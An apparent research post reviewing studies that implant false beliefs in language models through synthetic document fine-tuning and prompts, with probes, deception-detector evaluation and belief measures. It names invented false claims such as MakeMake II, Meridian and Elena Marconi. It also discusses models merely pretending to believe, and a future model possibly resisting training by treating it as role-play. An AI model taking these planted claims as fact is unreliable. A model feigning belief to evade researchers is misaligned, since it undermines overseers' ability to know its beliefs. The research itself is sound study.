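Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a separate training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim in a special section of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand claims, placing each document's claim in that section. They then gave the model claims it had never trained on.

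The belief rate counts only answers that act on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The results were weaker when a user pushed back, and a 27-billion-parameter model rarely used the claims without citing the prompt. Further training to stop the model from citing the prompt raised the belief rate, but this directly rewarded the model for doing well on the measure, so the improvement is hard to trust.

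Sutradhar and Roger decoded the model's middle layers into vocabulary and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while it answered. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim. In the model trained on documents, they were no more prominent for a false claim in the special section than for a true one.

All the model's information about these claims came from one sentence in the prompt rather than from training, yet its activations showed no sign that it represented them as false. The absence of such a sign therefore can't show that a model has stored a fact in its weights, let alone at an entity's name.

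Claims about events after the knowledge cutoff were among the easiest to implant with ordinary synthetic document training, but models that read them only in the prompt were more likely to cite the prompt as their source than with other claims. Sutradhar and Roger attribute this to the model's lack of prior knowledge about the events. Training on documents supplies that knowledge, but when the model has only a sentence in the prompt, its lack of other knowledge about the event is still detectable.

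### Can researchers assume that the model believes the claim?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, had hoped to use synthetic documents to give models known beliefs, because a researcher who knows what a model believes can tell when it's lying. They concluded that the training doesn't solve the problem of knowing what a model believes, because researchers still have to check whether it worked, using the same methods as for any other belief. A model might also be playing along with the documents, or believe the claim in one context and not in another.

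Slocum and colleagues tested whether models trained on documents were only pretending by comparing them with a model instructed to pretend. If they were pretending, they should behave like that model. The pretending model gave the expected answers to ordinary questions but did much worse when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, unlike the model trained on documents. This is a partial answer, and Smith and colleagues praise it as an example of how to check.

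The researchers also trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false description was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suspect that training had changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers. A future model might therefore resist the method by choosing to treat its training documents as role-play, though no model in the study did this without an instruction.

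The objection holds as a practical rule, since researchers can't assume that training has instilled a given belief. But there is strong evidence that it instills many plausible ones, at least in the sense of belief that both groups use, which is whether the belief predicts the model's behavior.

### Truth is not familiarity

Nearly all of this internal evidence concerns whether a model represents a *claim* as true. Most of the claims are about things the model had learned about long before the experiment, such as gravity, cakes and the Berlin Wall, so it already associated information with those names. A probe that labels a new statement about the Berlin Wall as true can't show how the model would represent a name that was new to it.

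The probe's score may not tell us much even when the entity is new. The small study of Llama 3 models included the false claim that astronomers had discovered a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024. Before any training on this claim, the probe already scored it 0.94 in the 3B model and 0.85 in the 8B model, where 1 means true. Training raised these scores by only 0.05 and 0.09. Because they started so high, the scores couldn't show that the model had gone from having no information about the planet to being trained on tens of thousands of documents about it.

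The events from after the cutoff come closest to taught entities, because nothing in pretraining contradicts them. Slocum and colleagues report that the original model declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions about these events because they were too recent, while the fine-tuned models declined only about a fifth, which looks a little like growing familiarity. However, many of the people involved in the events, including Donald Trump, Bashar al-Assad and the mayor of Istanbul, were well known before the cutoff.

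One test by Sutradhar and Roger comes closer to measuring familiarity. They gave models the start of a sentence about whether an entity was real or fictional, recorded the probability of "real", and subtracted the average for fictional entities from the average for real ones. The fictional entities included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and new inventions, such as the Ondari River. Models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real from fictional. The model given its claims in the prompt kept most of this ability.

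This suggests that training on synthetic documents can make invented names seem more real to a model, even when the names are unrelated to the documents. That is another reason to compare taught names with untaught ones in the same model. Seeming real is also different from being familiar, since models can describe Hogwarts in detail and still identify it as fictional.

The descriptions behind the false claims include invented people and places that would suit such a study better. One is Elena Marconi, an economist who supposedly discovered a pattern in how traders set prices. Another is Meridian, the capital of a third main island of New Zealand. A model trained on the documents about Marconi cited her research when asked to improve a trading algorithm, so it had learned something about her. Nobody seems to have measured enrichment or familiarity at her name.

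Researchers could measure both while repeating the diversity experiment. They would train one model on varied documents about Marconi and another on paraphrases of one description, with her name appearing equally often in each set. If the varied documents produced a richer representation at her name, that would explain why models use facts learned from varied documents more widely. If the two representations looked alike, the advantage would have to come from elsewhere, such as the later layers that use the fact.
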